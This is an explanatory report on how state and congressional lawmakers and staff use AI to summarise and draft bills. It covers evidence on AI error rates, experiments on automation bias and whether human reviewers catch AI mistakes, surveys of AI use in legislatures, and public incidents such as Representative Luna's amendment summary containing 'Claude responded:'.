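The 1% is invented and the 15% is only loosely based on the Japanese study. In the first case, the two claims about current law would account for nearly 80% of the expected errors, so an aide with only a few minutes to check the summary should start with any sentence that contains "under current law" or "would increase".

Pasting in the current law should help, but a bill may amend several laws, each of which may depend on definitions elsewhere. A tool that finds these laws automatically saves time, but its searches can go wrong in the same ways as those of the research tools. For example, it could return a version of section 12(b) from before the latest amendment.

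### How the 2024 figures reached South Dakota's legislators

The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) is an example of how old results can reach lawmakers. The council gives the state legislature nonpartisan research and legal help. It presented this draft memorandum to the Legislature's Executive Board on August 26, 2026, according to *LRC Warns Legislators* (Heidelberger, 2026), a post on a South Dakota politics blog.

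The memorandum gives hallucination rates on legal queries of 58–82% for general-purpose chatbots, more than 34% for Westlaw's tool and more than 17% for LexisNexis's, citing Stanford HAI's May 2024 post *AI on Trial*. The council correctly describes the figures as results for legal queries and legal research, but the main text doesn't mention that the chatbots dated from 2023 or that the research tools had changed since the test. The year 2024 appears only in a footnote.

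The memorandum also lists summarising among the AI uses that South Dakota's executive branch allows, but gives no error rate for it. A legislator deciding whether to trust an AI bill summary would find only the error rates for legal questions, and could easily assume that they apply to summaries too.

Heidelberger took the figures as a measure of how AI performs in government work today. Heidelberger argues that a worker who made mistakes this often would be fired, and warns that legislators who ask chatbots about laws are spreading false information. Asking about laws is at least close to what the researchers tested. But the comparison with a worker treats old models' error rate on deliberately difficult questions as the normal error rate of current models.

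RAG adds documents to a prompt, so it can work with a general-purpose model. Magesh and colleagues write that Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. The memorandum wrongly states that RAG works only with specialised models trained on less data. Its readers could miss that an ordinary chatbot can offer some of the same benefit if they give it both the bill to be summarised and the law it amends.

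The council still has good reasons to be careful. John McCullough, who leads it, asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue and got an answer citing a South Dakota law that did not exist, according to Dakota Free Press' *Numerous Legislators Surrendering Duty to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When McCullough pointed this out, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. This error of recall is a better argument against using a chatbot to find laws than against using one to summarise a bill, but the same kind of error could appear in a summary's description of current law.

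The council also helps lawmakers draft bills, as the Brookings Register reported, so a mistake its staff miss could end up in law. McCullough says South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any state, which makes AI more attractive but leaves fewer people to check its output.

The memorandum mainly advises having procedures that keep AI errors out of finished work. This advice would make sense even if errors were rare, so it doesn't depend on the 2024 figures. Those figures are much less useful for deciding how much checking each summary needs.

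## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The South Dakota council's advice depends on someone catching AI errors before they reach a finished memo or bill. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how often legislative staff catch these errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments with doctors, police officers, civil servants and students in a flight simulator. In several, people followed bad advice even when they had the information to see it was wrong.

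### Following bad advice and missing what the system misses

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistakes, which psychologists call commission errors and omission errors. A reader makes a commission error by acting on a system's wrong output, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The term "omission error" refers to the reader's mistake, not to a fact missing from a summary.

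Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

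Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' results overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it, because it helped with the many events it handled correctly. AI summaries could similarly improve a staffer's work on average while causing some mistakes that the staffer would not have made by reading the bill.

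The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can therefore doubt a tool and still fail to check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The participants were students earning course credit, and pressing buttons in a simulator is very different from reading a bill. Policy staff have more at stake, which should make them more careful. But checking takes an aide more work, because they have to open the bill and find the right clause, while the students could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen.

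### Why workload and rare errors weaken checking

In their review of this kind of research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not solve the problem. An aide who reads summaries between meetings and phone calls works under similar conditions.

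The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

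Staff may check AI summaries least carefully where errors are most common, especially when a bill amends existing law. Sentences about current law take longer to check than sentences about the bill itself, because staff have to find another statute. A model is also more likely to get these sentences wrong if it has only the bill.

Reviewers probably check less carefully when errors are rare. Someone who has checked 50 summaries without finding a mistake has learned that checking rarely turns up errors, and may only skim the next summary. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

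A hypothetical office shows what this could mean. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI summaries contain a material error and that staff catch 60% of those errors:

> 10 × (1 − 0.60) = 4 flawed summaries get through

The office then switches to a better tool, which makes a material error in only 2 of every 100 summaries. Staff now find so few mistakes that they check less carefully and catch only 30%:

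> 2 × (1 − 0.30) = 1.4 flawed summaries get through

The office is better off because fewer errors get through, even though its staff now miss 70% of the errors instead of 40%. Even if they stopped checking, only two flawed summaries would get through, half as many as with the old tool.

The advantage could disappear if the office used the better tool more. With 300 summaries instead of 100, about 4.2 flawed ones would get through. The harm could also grow even at the same volume if staff who had used summaries only to sort bills began using them to advise on votes.

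Checking also catches far fewer errors per hour. If each check takes 10 minutes, checking 100 summaries takes almost 17 hours. Staff spend about 2.8 hours for each error they catch with the old tool and about 28 hours with the new one. An aide who then checks less is not necessarily careless, because the time might be better spent reading a few important bills in full.

### Officials and advice that fits their expectations

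Two Dutch projects suggest that people making decisions for public bodies do not simply defer to computers. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) first study, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, so the study found no evidence of automation bias.

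Another study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers ran the experiment with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and they found no effect of stereotypes either. They suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the problem.

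These studies tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. People who follow the two equally could still accept a lot of wrong advice from both, so the results are less reassuring for policy staff than they might seem. An aide who trusts AI summaries as much as CRS summaries would show no automation bias by this measure, but would trust the AI summaries too much if they contained more errors.

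*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

Intuition can help people catch strange errors, but it offers little protection against plausible ones. An aide would probably question a summary that described a rural clinics bill as a change to fishing quotas. The same aide might accept a false claim that the bill bars hospital-operated clinics from receiving grants, because bills often contain exclusions like that. Political expectations could have a similar effect, since an aide who expects the other party's bill to cut a programme may not check a summary that says it does.

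Professionals may be more careful than the participants in many experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no evidence of it used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Experts doing realistic tasks also showed much weaker bias in some of the nine studies that found it.

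This is a good reason not to apply results from students and online workers directly to policy staff. But some experiments with doctors have found large effects, so experts are not necessarily safe.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

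Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the harm in the cases that had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the doctors with flawed advice must have got only about 62% of the other three right:

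> (90.5% + 61.7%) / 2 = 76.1%

On that assumption, the errors lowered accuracy by nearly 29 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger.

The trial is often relevant to offices that plan to rely on staff training. Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that the training was not enough to prevent the problem.

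Experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

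| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The figures somewhat overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, which may have raised accuracy, rather than with no suggestion.

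A smaller simulation had a similar result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training and found that the more advanced ones were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if half of the junior residents accepted a misleading estimate, only about 8% of the senior ones would. With so few residents, the true difference could be considerably smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

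An aide in a member's personal office often covers many subjects, and so may be closer to a non-specialist than to a senior radiologist. Committee staff who have worked on one area of law for years should catch more errors, at least in summaries of bills in that area. An experienced tax aide might notice that a summary has called a deduction a credit, but have no advantage with a bill about fisheries.

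These experiments may also overstate how well reviewers would catch a reliable tool's errors. Half of the recommendations shown to the flawed-advice group in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors, as did 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. If people check less carefully when errors are rare, they would catch a smaller share of the errors from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

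Another difference is that the doctors already had the facts of each case and had to decide whether the AI's advice fitted them. An aide who reads a summary instead of the bill has nothing to check the summary against. Once the aide opens the bill, though, checking may be easier than diagnosing a patient, because the aide can simply see whether a clause contains an effective date, for example.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

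Many AI tools add citations so that users can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use these citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. They then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. The errors in the LLM's answers were its own, not planted by the researchers.

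The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The benefit came with new mistakes, as it did for Skitka's students.

In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one source did.

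These percentages are rough because they come from so few decisions. The result also doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source.

Even so, a similar problem could easily arise with bills. Suppose an AI summary says that hospital-operated clinics could no longer receive grants and cites the correct clause. An aide who follows the citation will find a sentence about hospital-operated clinics that contains the words "does not apply". If the aide is reading quickly, they could take this as confirmation and miss that the clause leaves the optional grants in place.

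Citations are still worth having. The AI's answer was correct 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A missing or irrelevant citation is therefore a useful warning, but a citation that seems to fit is weaker evidence that the claim is true.

Explanations have similar limits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

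### Where human review has worked better

Reviewers have caught most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who reviews such a note has usually just seen the patient, and a misheard word often makes no sense in context. An aide who has not read the bill has no such knowledge to check a summary against, and an LLM's mistakes usually read smoothly.

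*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also reports that cardiologists overseeing AMIE, a medical LLM, usually identified its hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. AMIE also corrected itself when cardiologists asked about a mistake.

Nobody planted these errors, so the cardiologists' findings could not be compared with a complete list. The count would miss any hallucination that none of them noticed. Asking a model about a mistake helps only if the reader already suspects one.

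*For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to find. The trials with doctors in Pakistan, radiologists and dermatologists all tested wrong advice rather than missing facts, so they provide little evidence on this problem. Skitka's experiment is more relevant, since the students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce. But those events were visible on the screen, unlike an exception that a summary leaves out.

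There is less evidence on ordinary use than people's confidence in human review would suggest. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI notes, points out that review works only if the reviewer is competent at it and actually does it. It argues that published studies of these tools in use have measured neither, and have focused on time saved and workload instead. An office that judged AI summaries by hours saved would likewise not learn whether staff were checking them properly, and its results would look best if staff stopped checking altogether.

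### Highlighting sources and forming a view first

One possible remedy is to highlight the passages a summary is based on, so that reviewers can check it more easily. Norkute and colleagues tested this with legal experts in 2021. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, the highlighting increased the experts' trust in the summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. The paper does not mention any effect on accuracy.

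Without a measure of accuracy, it is hard to know whether faster editing or greater trust is good. People could edit faster because they find the evidence sooner or because they check less of it. Greater trust is an improvement only if the summaries are accurate enough to justify it. Highlighting is also unlikely to reveal an omission if it takes readers only to passages that the summary used.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype that tries to address this by listing facts from the testimony that the summary leaves out. In one example, the prototype also marks a citation as insufficient because the testimony supports a figure of $10 million but not the claim that the figure refers to life insurance. The paper demonstrates these features but doesn't test whether they help lawyers catch more errors.

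Another idea is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. Chanda and colleagues did this with every doctor in their study, and the doctors still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with the AI's. Since no group saw the AI's answer first, the study can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. They did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

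For bills, answering first would mean reading the bill, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A quicker version would be to write down a few questions before opening the summary, such as whether the bill covers hospital-operated clinics. If the summary didn't answer one, the aide would know to look in the bill. This remains untested with policy staff, but Fox and colleagues tested a similar approach with LLM judges, which found more omissions when they first listed the facts to look for.

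### Warnings, second readers and accountability

Offices can also tell staff to check AI output, or have a second person review it. Skitka tested both in another simulator experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

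Only the explanation of the two errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could check. Students who had to check averaged 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The "Verify" prompts had no detectable effect.

None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. If the same holds for summaries, a warning that explains how AI goes wrong could help staff question false statements but do little to help them notice omissions.

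Working in pairs did not help either, which is more surprising. Two people who each missed 31% of unannounced events independently would both miss only about 10%:

> 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

That would be about 0.6 of the six events. The pairs in the experiment did no better than people working alone. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a supervisor has other work to do. Skitka had noted before the test that people sometimes put in less effort when they share a task. Two readers may also miss the same things for the same reason. If an aide and a supervisor both read only the summary, neither can see an exception it leaves out.

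Holding people accountable for their work has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, so this doesn't prove that the feeling made them careful.

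Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that blaming such errors on "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures do not address every cause. For instance, an aide might open the bill intending to check the summary but look only at the clauses the summary mentions. More diligence would not help much, because the summary has already influenced where the aide looks.

People may also misremember what they checked. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An aide could similarly remember seeing a provision in the bill when it appeared only in the summary, so staff's accounts of their own checking are weak evidence of how many errors they catch.

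## How legislative staff use AI and what has gone wrong

Experiments on doctors and students provide only indirect evidence of what happens in a legislature. The direct evidence consists of surveys, licence counts, interviews and a few public mistakes. It leaves little doubt that lawmakers and staff now routinely use AI, and that some of them use it to summarise bills before voting. There is far less evidence on how often they check the results.

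### How many people use AI

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) surveys legislative staff about AI. The share who use it rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were the most common tools. NCSL does not appear to have published a 2026 figure, but the share is probably higher now.

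McNally doesn't give the number of respondents. If 100 people answered each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points, and a 24-point rise would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 25 people answered each year, the margin would be about 25 points, and the rise could be due to chance.

The mix of staff who answered the survey may affect its accuracy more than the number who did. Staff who like AI may be more likely to answer, which would inflate the reported share of users, while staff who use it without permission may deny it. NCSL's Will Clark thinks the true share is higher, because the survey only captures people "willing to admit that they're using this".

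It is also unclear what the 20% measures. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024) presents NCSL's 2024 survey results by state instead. Staff from at least 8 states said they were using AI tools, and staff from at least 20 said they were considering it. Each state counts once, however many of its staff use AI. Clark's slides list bill report summaries among the uses of ChatGPT, so at least a few people in state legislatures were using it for summaries by April 2024.

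In a larger survey, Penta Group questioned 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues (42%). The share who said AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% versus 57%). Axios doesn't report results for Congress alone, so the figure for congressional aides could be well above or below 60%.

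Most of the 40 Ohio state legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 said they used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Only 3%, or one person, thought people should avoid AI. But the Ohio legislature has 132 members, and the other 92 may have different habits.

Licence counts don't depend on staff admitting that they use AI. By April 2023, the House had issued 40 ChatGPT Plus licences to interested offices, according to the Washington Examiner. It bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. Roughly half are now in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

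People with the 3,000 or so idle Copilot licences may still use AI, because House staff can also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. A press aide, for example, has a good reason to prefer another tool because Copilot's filters block requests to criticise parties or politicians. An active licence also doesn't show much about how its owner uses Copilot. Someone who tried it once to tidy up an email could count the same as someone who summarises ten bills a day.

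None of these published results includes the share of people who use AI to summarise bills, or the share who check the summaries.

### Looking for AI in the Congressional Record

Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* measured AI use by running the Congressional Record and the text of all bills proposed since January 2023 through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 25% of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated.

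Nearly all of the AI-written text was ceremonial. "Extensions of remarks" are written items, such as congratulations to a constituent, that members add to the Congressional Record without delivering them. Pangram classed about 26% of these as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches. The figure for speeches roughly doubled when those written with some AI help were included.

Decker describes Pangram as exceptionally accurate, with an emphasis on avoiding false positives, but a reader doubted that it could avoid them entirely. If Pangram wrongly flagged even 1% of the texts that people wrote themselves, about a third of the flagged speeches would be false alarms, compared with 3% of the flagged extensions. Speeches from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would be a good test of this error rate, because a chatbot almost certainly wrote none of them, but Decker's collection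 starts just after the release.

Decker also had to withdraw the original post's claim that aides who changed offices took their AI habits with them. Decker found a mistake in how the analysis handled the general rise in AI use over time, and correcting it removed the evidence for the claim.

The biggest limitation here is that a detector can only find AI in published text. If an aide reads an AI summary and tells the member how to vote, Pangram has no text to examine. So although Decker's figures are fairly good evidence that offices trust AI to write tributes, they provide almost no evidence about whether offices trust it to read bills.

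### Summaries that arrive without a prompt

Staff can also read AI summaries without opening a chatbot. LexisNexis has built them into State Net, its service for tracking state bills and regulations. The summaries cover what a bill does, how it changes prior law or an earlier version, what it requires for compliance, whom it affects and what penalties it sets.

The feature applies to bill texts added after December 16, 2025. Each new version of a bill gets its own summary, which helps aides avoid the common problem of relying on a summary of the introduced bill after a committee has rewritten it.

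State Net does not produce AI summaries of budget bills, resolutions, or texts shorter than 1,500 or longer than 500,000 characters. LexisNexis says more than 95% of the bills in the service fall within these length limits. Excluding very long texts is sensible because omissions are likely to be worst in them, but staff also have the least time to read these texts themselves.

LexisNexis says the summaries rely entirely on official text stored in State Net. This should reduce fabricated content, but the tests of legal research tools showed that a model can misread a real source. The company's description of the feature gives no error rate.

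Politico Pro and other services offer something similar. FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, an AI tracker that also helps draft policy reports and forecasts whether bills will pass, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* In Iowa's House, staff from both parties used a platform called Legible in 2025 to analyse bills and track more than 2,000 of them, McNally reports. Its chat feature lets them ask questions about a bill.

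Surveys may miss this kind of use, since an aide could read State Net's summaries every morning and truthfully say they don't use a chatbot. Aides may also trust these summaries more than a chatbot's because they come from a service their office pays for and appear next to the official text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What people hand over and what they keep

The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, some anonymously. They described using AI to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and the subcommittee he works for has used AI to suggest witnesses.

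Lawmakers mostly described using AI for simple lookups. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. He said of the answers, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," but he thought they put people on the right path. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes.

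*Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (Irwin, 2026) reports that some Kansas lawmakers use chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. Congressional aides told the Washington Examiner in April 2025 that they were trying ChatGPT for section-by-section summaries and for finding contradictions within a bill.

Many of the same staff also limit how they use AI. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, asks Claude for reporters' contact details but won't use it to write to them or to produce anything in Fields's name. Another press secretary had to speak to an assistant about using AI to write in the member's voice, which was against office policy. The Senate committee aide who told the Examiner about using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports never gives it anything sensitive.

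Most of these limits protect private information or govern what the member says publicly. Hardly any cover what staff read to form an opinion. A wrong summary can do more damage than a dull speech, yet most of these accounts describe AI summaries as permitted. The limits make sense for a press office, because a clumsy AI-written speech is embarrassing in a way that a private summary is not.

A few people are wary of using AI for reading, legal analysis or drafting. Kansas representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton reads testimony "with my own eyes" and says the legislature already has staff to write summaries. John McCullough of South Dakota's Legislative Research Council isn't convinced that any AI tool can reliably work out whether a bill conflicts with existing law, according to Hult's *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (2026). Altaf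 Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, thinks chatbots could help with quick research but shouldn't be used for drafting, because adding or dropping a "not" can change what a bill means.

### The checks people say they make

Nearly everyone who described using AI also said that it makes mistakes. Staffers told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills. Kansas representative Nick Hoheisel has seen AI hallucinate about case law and urges colleagues to "double and triple check their work". These warnings seem sincere, but they describe what people think they should do, which may differ from what they do. People also have an obvious reason to sound careful when they talk to a reporter about AI.

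Some staff described their checks in enough detail to assess. The Senate committee aide gets an AI summary of a 40- or 50-page report and then decides whether to read further. "If something jumps out, I go to the full report," the aide said. This is a reasonable way to sort documents, but information missing from the summary can't prompt the aide to read the full report.

South Dakota representative Kent Roe runs all his draft bills through the chatbot Grok and asks the same question repeatedly. He takes nine similar answers out of ten as a sign that Grok is working, and ten different answers as a sign that it isn't. The experiment by Curran and colleagues gives this method some support, but a model can make the same mistake or leave out the same minor-looking clause every time.

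State senator Amber Hulse instead used AI summaries to find where to look in other states' laws. Colleagues on the South Dakota Senate's judiciary committee wanted to know how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and she had two days to find out. This use is safer if she then read the laws themselves, because readers usually notice a wrong reference when they reach the section. They could still easily overlook a state that the summaries left out.

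Several South Dakota lawmakers told Hult that they trust the process instead, because the research council's review and the series of votes a bill needs would catch errors. The council's review does protect the text of the law, but it doesn't help a member who votes on a sound bill after reading a bad summary of it. A later vote is also a weak safeguard if the people casting it read the same summary.

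### What others could observe

Public proceedings show a few of these habits directly. On February 5, 2026, South Dakota representative Al Novstrup spoke on the House floor in favor of a bill to make ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine more widely available. He told members he wasn't qualified to judge the subject, but had learned some things "by just doing some quick artificial intelligence". He then read aloud parts of Google's AI summary for a search on off-label prescribing.

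He later told Hult that people should always be sceptical of such summaries but also give them consideration. He was open about his source, so his colleagues could at least discount it, but they still heard a lawmaker read out an AI summary on a medical question he said he couldn't answer.

A week later, Representative John Hughes told a committee that Roe had run his property tax bill through AI and that he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill. At the same meeting, Representative Scott Odenbach said he had used a little AI on his own tax bill, "but maybe not enough". When Roe asked if he had checked that it fitted the existing tax system, Odenbach replied that he probably should have run it through an AI "constitutional stress test". The exchange suggests that some members see using AI as a way to check a bill, and not as a step that itself needs checking.

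State senator Liz Larson thinks standards of rigour have dropped over the past year, and that colleagues are no longer ashamed to say they have just looked something up. This is one senator's impression, but at least it describes other people's behaviour rather than her own. Hulse has also noticed more floor speeches that sound AI-written.

The interviews probably give too flattering a picture, and these scenes too bleak a one. A reporter wouldn't notice a lawmaker who quietly compares a summary with the bill and corrects it.

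### How deadlines change the choice

In February 2026, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. Sawyer Clayton blamed leaders for a "dangerous breakneck speed" and said many people were probably turning to chatbots "because they have no other choice".

If a member spent ten minutes checking an AI summary of each bill, the checks alone would take:

> 113 × 10 minutes = 1,130 minutes, or almost 19 hours

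That doesn't fit into two days of debates and votes. Some of the bills would have been familiar from earlier hearings, and a member can skip the uncontroversial ones. Even so, summaries are useful because time is short, and for the same reason the advice to double- and triple-check everything is hard to follow.

Congress has the same problem when huge bills arrive hours before a vote. In these cases, the fair comparison is often between an AI summary and not reading the bill at all. A member who would otherwise vote on a colleague's word might learn something from an unchecked summary. But the member could also trust the summary more than it deserves, with little chance of discovering this before the vote.

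### A summary that contained "Claude responded:"

The best-known mistake so far comes from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. In June 2026, the office filed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The accompanying summary began with garbled text that included a time, four question marks and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had pasted in part of a conversation with the chatbot, and the text went into the House Rules Committee's public record.

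Washington Post reporter John Hudson posted a screenshot on June 24, and the line has since disappeared from the summary, according to The Advocate. Houghtaling's (2026) headline, *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, overstates the evidence, because the pasted text shows only that the office used Claude on the summary.

Luna first posted that staff "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit", and that this was "not a shocker" because most staff use it. She then deleted those posts and wrote that staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, according to Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* reported that she also denied that her office ever drafts legislation with AI. She later told the Post there was "nothing illegal about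 him doing a summary", referring to the staffer who prefers Claude.

After "Claude responded:", the filed summary said that the amendment requires the Secretary of Defense to designate the military's work at the southwest border as a named operation. The clean summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the bill, starts with the same 23 words, so Claude's wording survived. The published text doesn't show whether Claude wrote the summary or only tidied it up.

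The Post did not report any mistake in how the summary described the amendment. The failure was in the final check, because anyone who read the first line before filing would have seen the problem. The Next Web reported that Luna later said she had told her staff to double-check, but it isn't clear whether she told them before or after the mistake.

Members filed hundreds of amendments to this bill, and few people will have read them all. In its list of amendments to the previous year's defence bill, the House Rules Committee noted that the summaries were "derived from information provided by sponsors". An aide's error in a sponsor's summary could therefore reach every office that uses such a list to decide how to vote.

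The case became public only because the staffer copied an extra line at the top. Without that line, the summary would have looked like all the others, whether or not it was accurate.

### Drafts that House lawyers had to repair

In August 2026, Politico reported that AI-written drafts were burdening the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Its reporter, Owen Dahlkamp, spoke to eight officials with present or past ties to the office, according to The Next Web. A technology adviser to the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves.

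This case is about drafting, which is harder than summarising. Politico's sources described three kinds of error: confusing types of tax break, defining "state" too narrowly, and citing existing laws incorrectly. The first two can also mislead a reader of a summary. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called the incorrect citations "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

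It is hard to say how much of the office's workload comes from AI. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the same period of this one. Over the first 13 months, however, requests rose only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to figures The Next Web took from testimony in March 2026 by Warren Burke, who leads the office. Subtracting the first 60 days from each total leaves:

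> previous Congress: 21,979 − 3,271 = 18,708 requests
>
> this Congress: 23,239 − 5,623 = 17,616 requests

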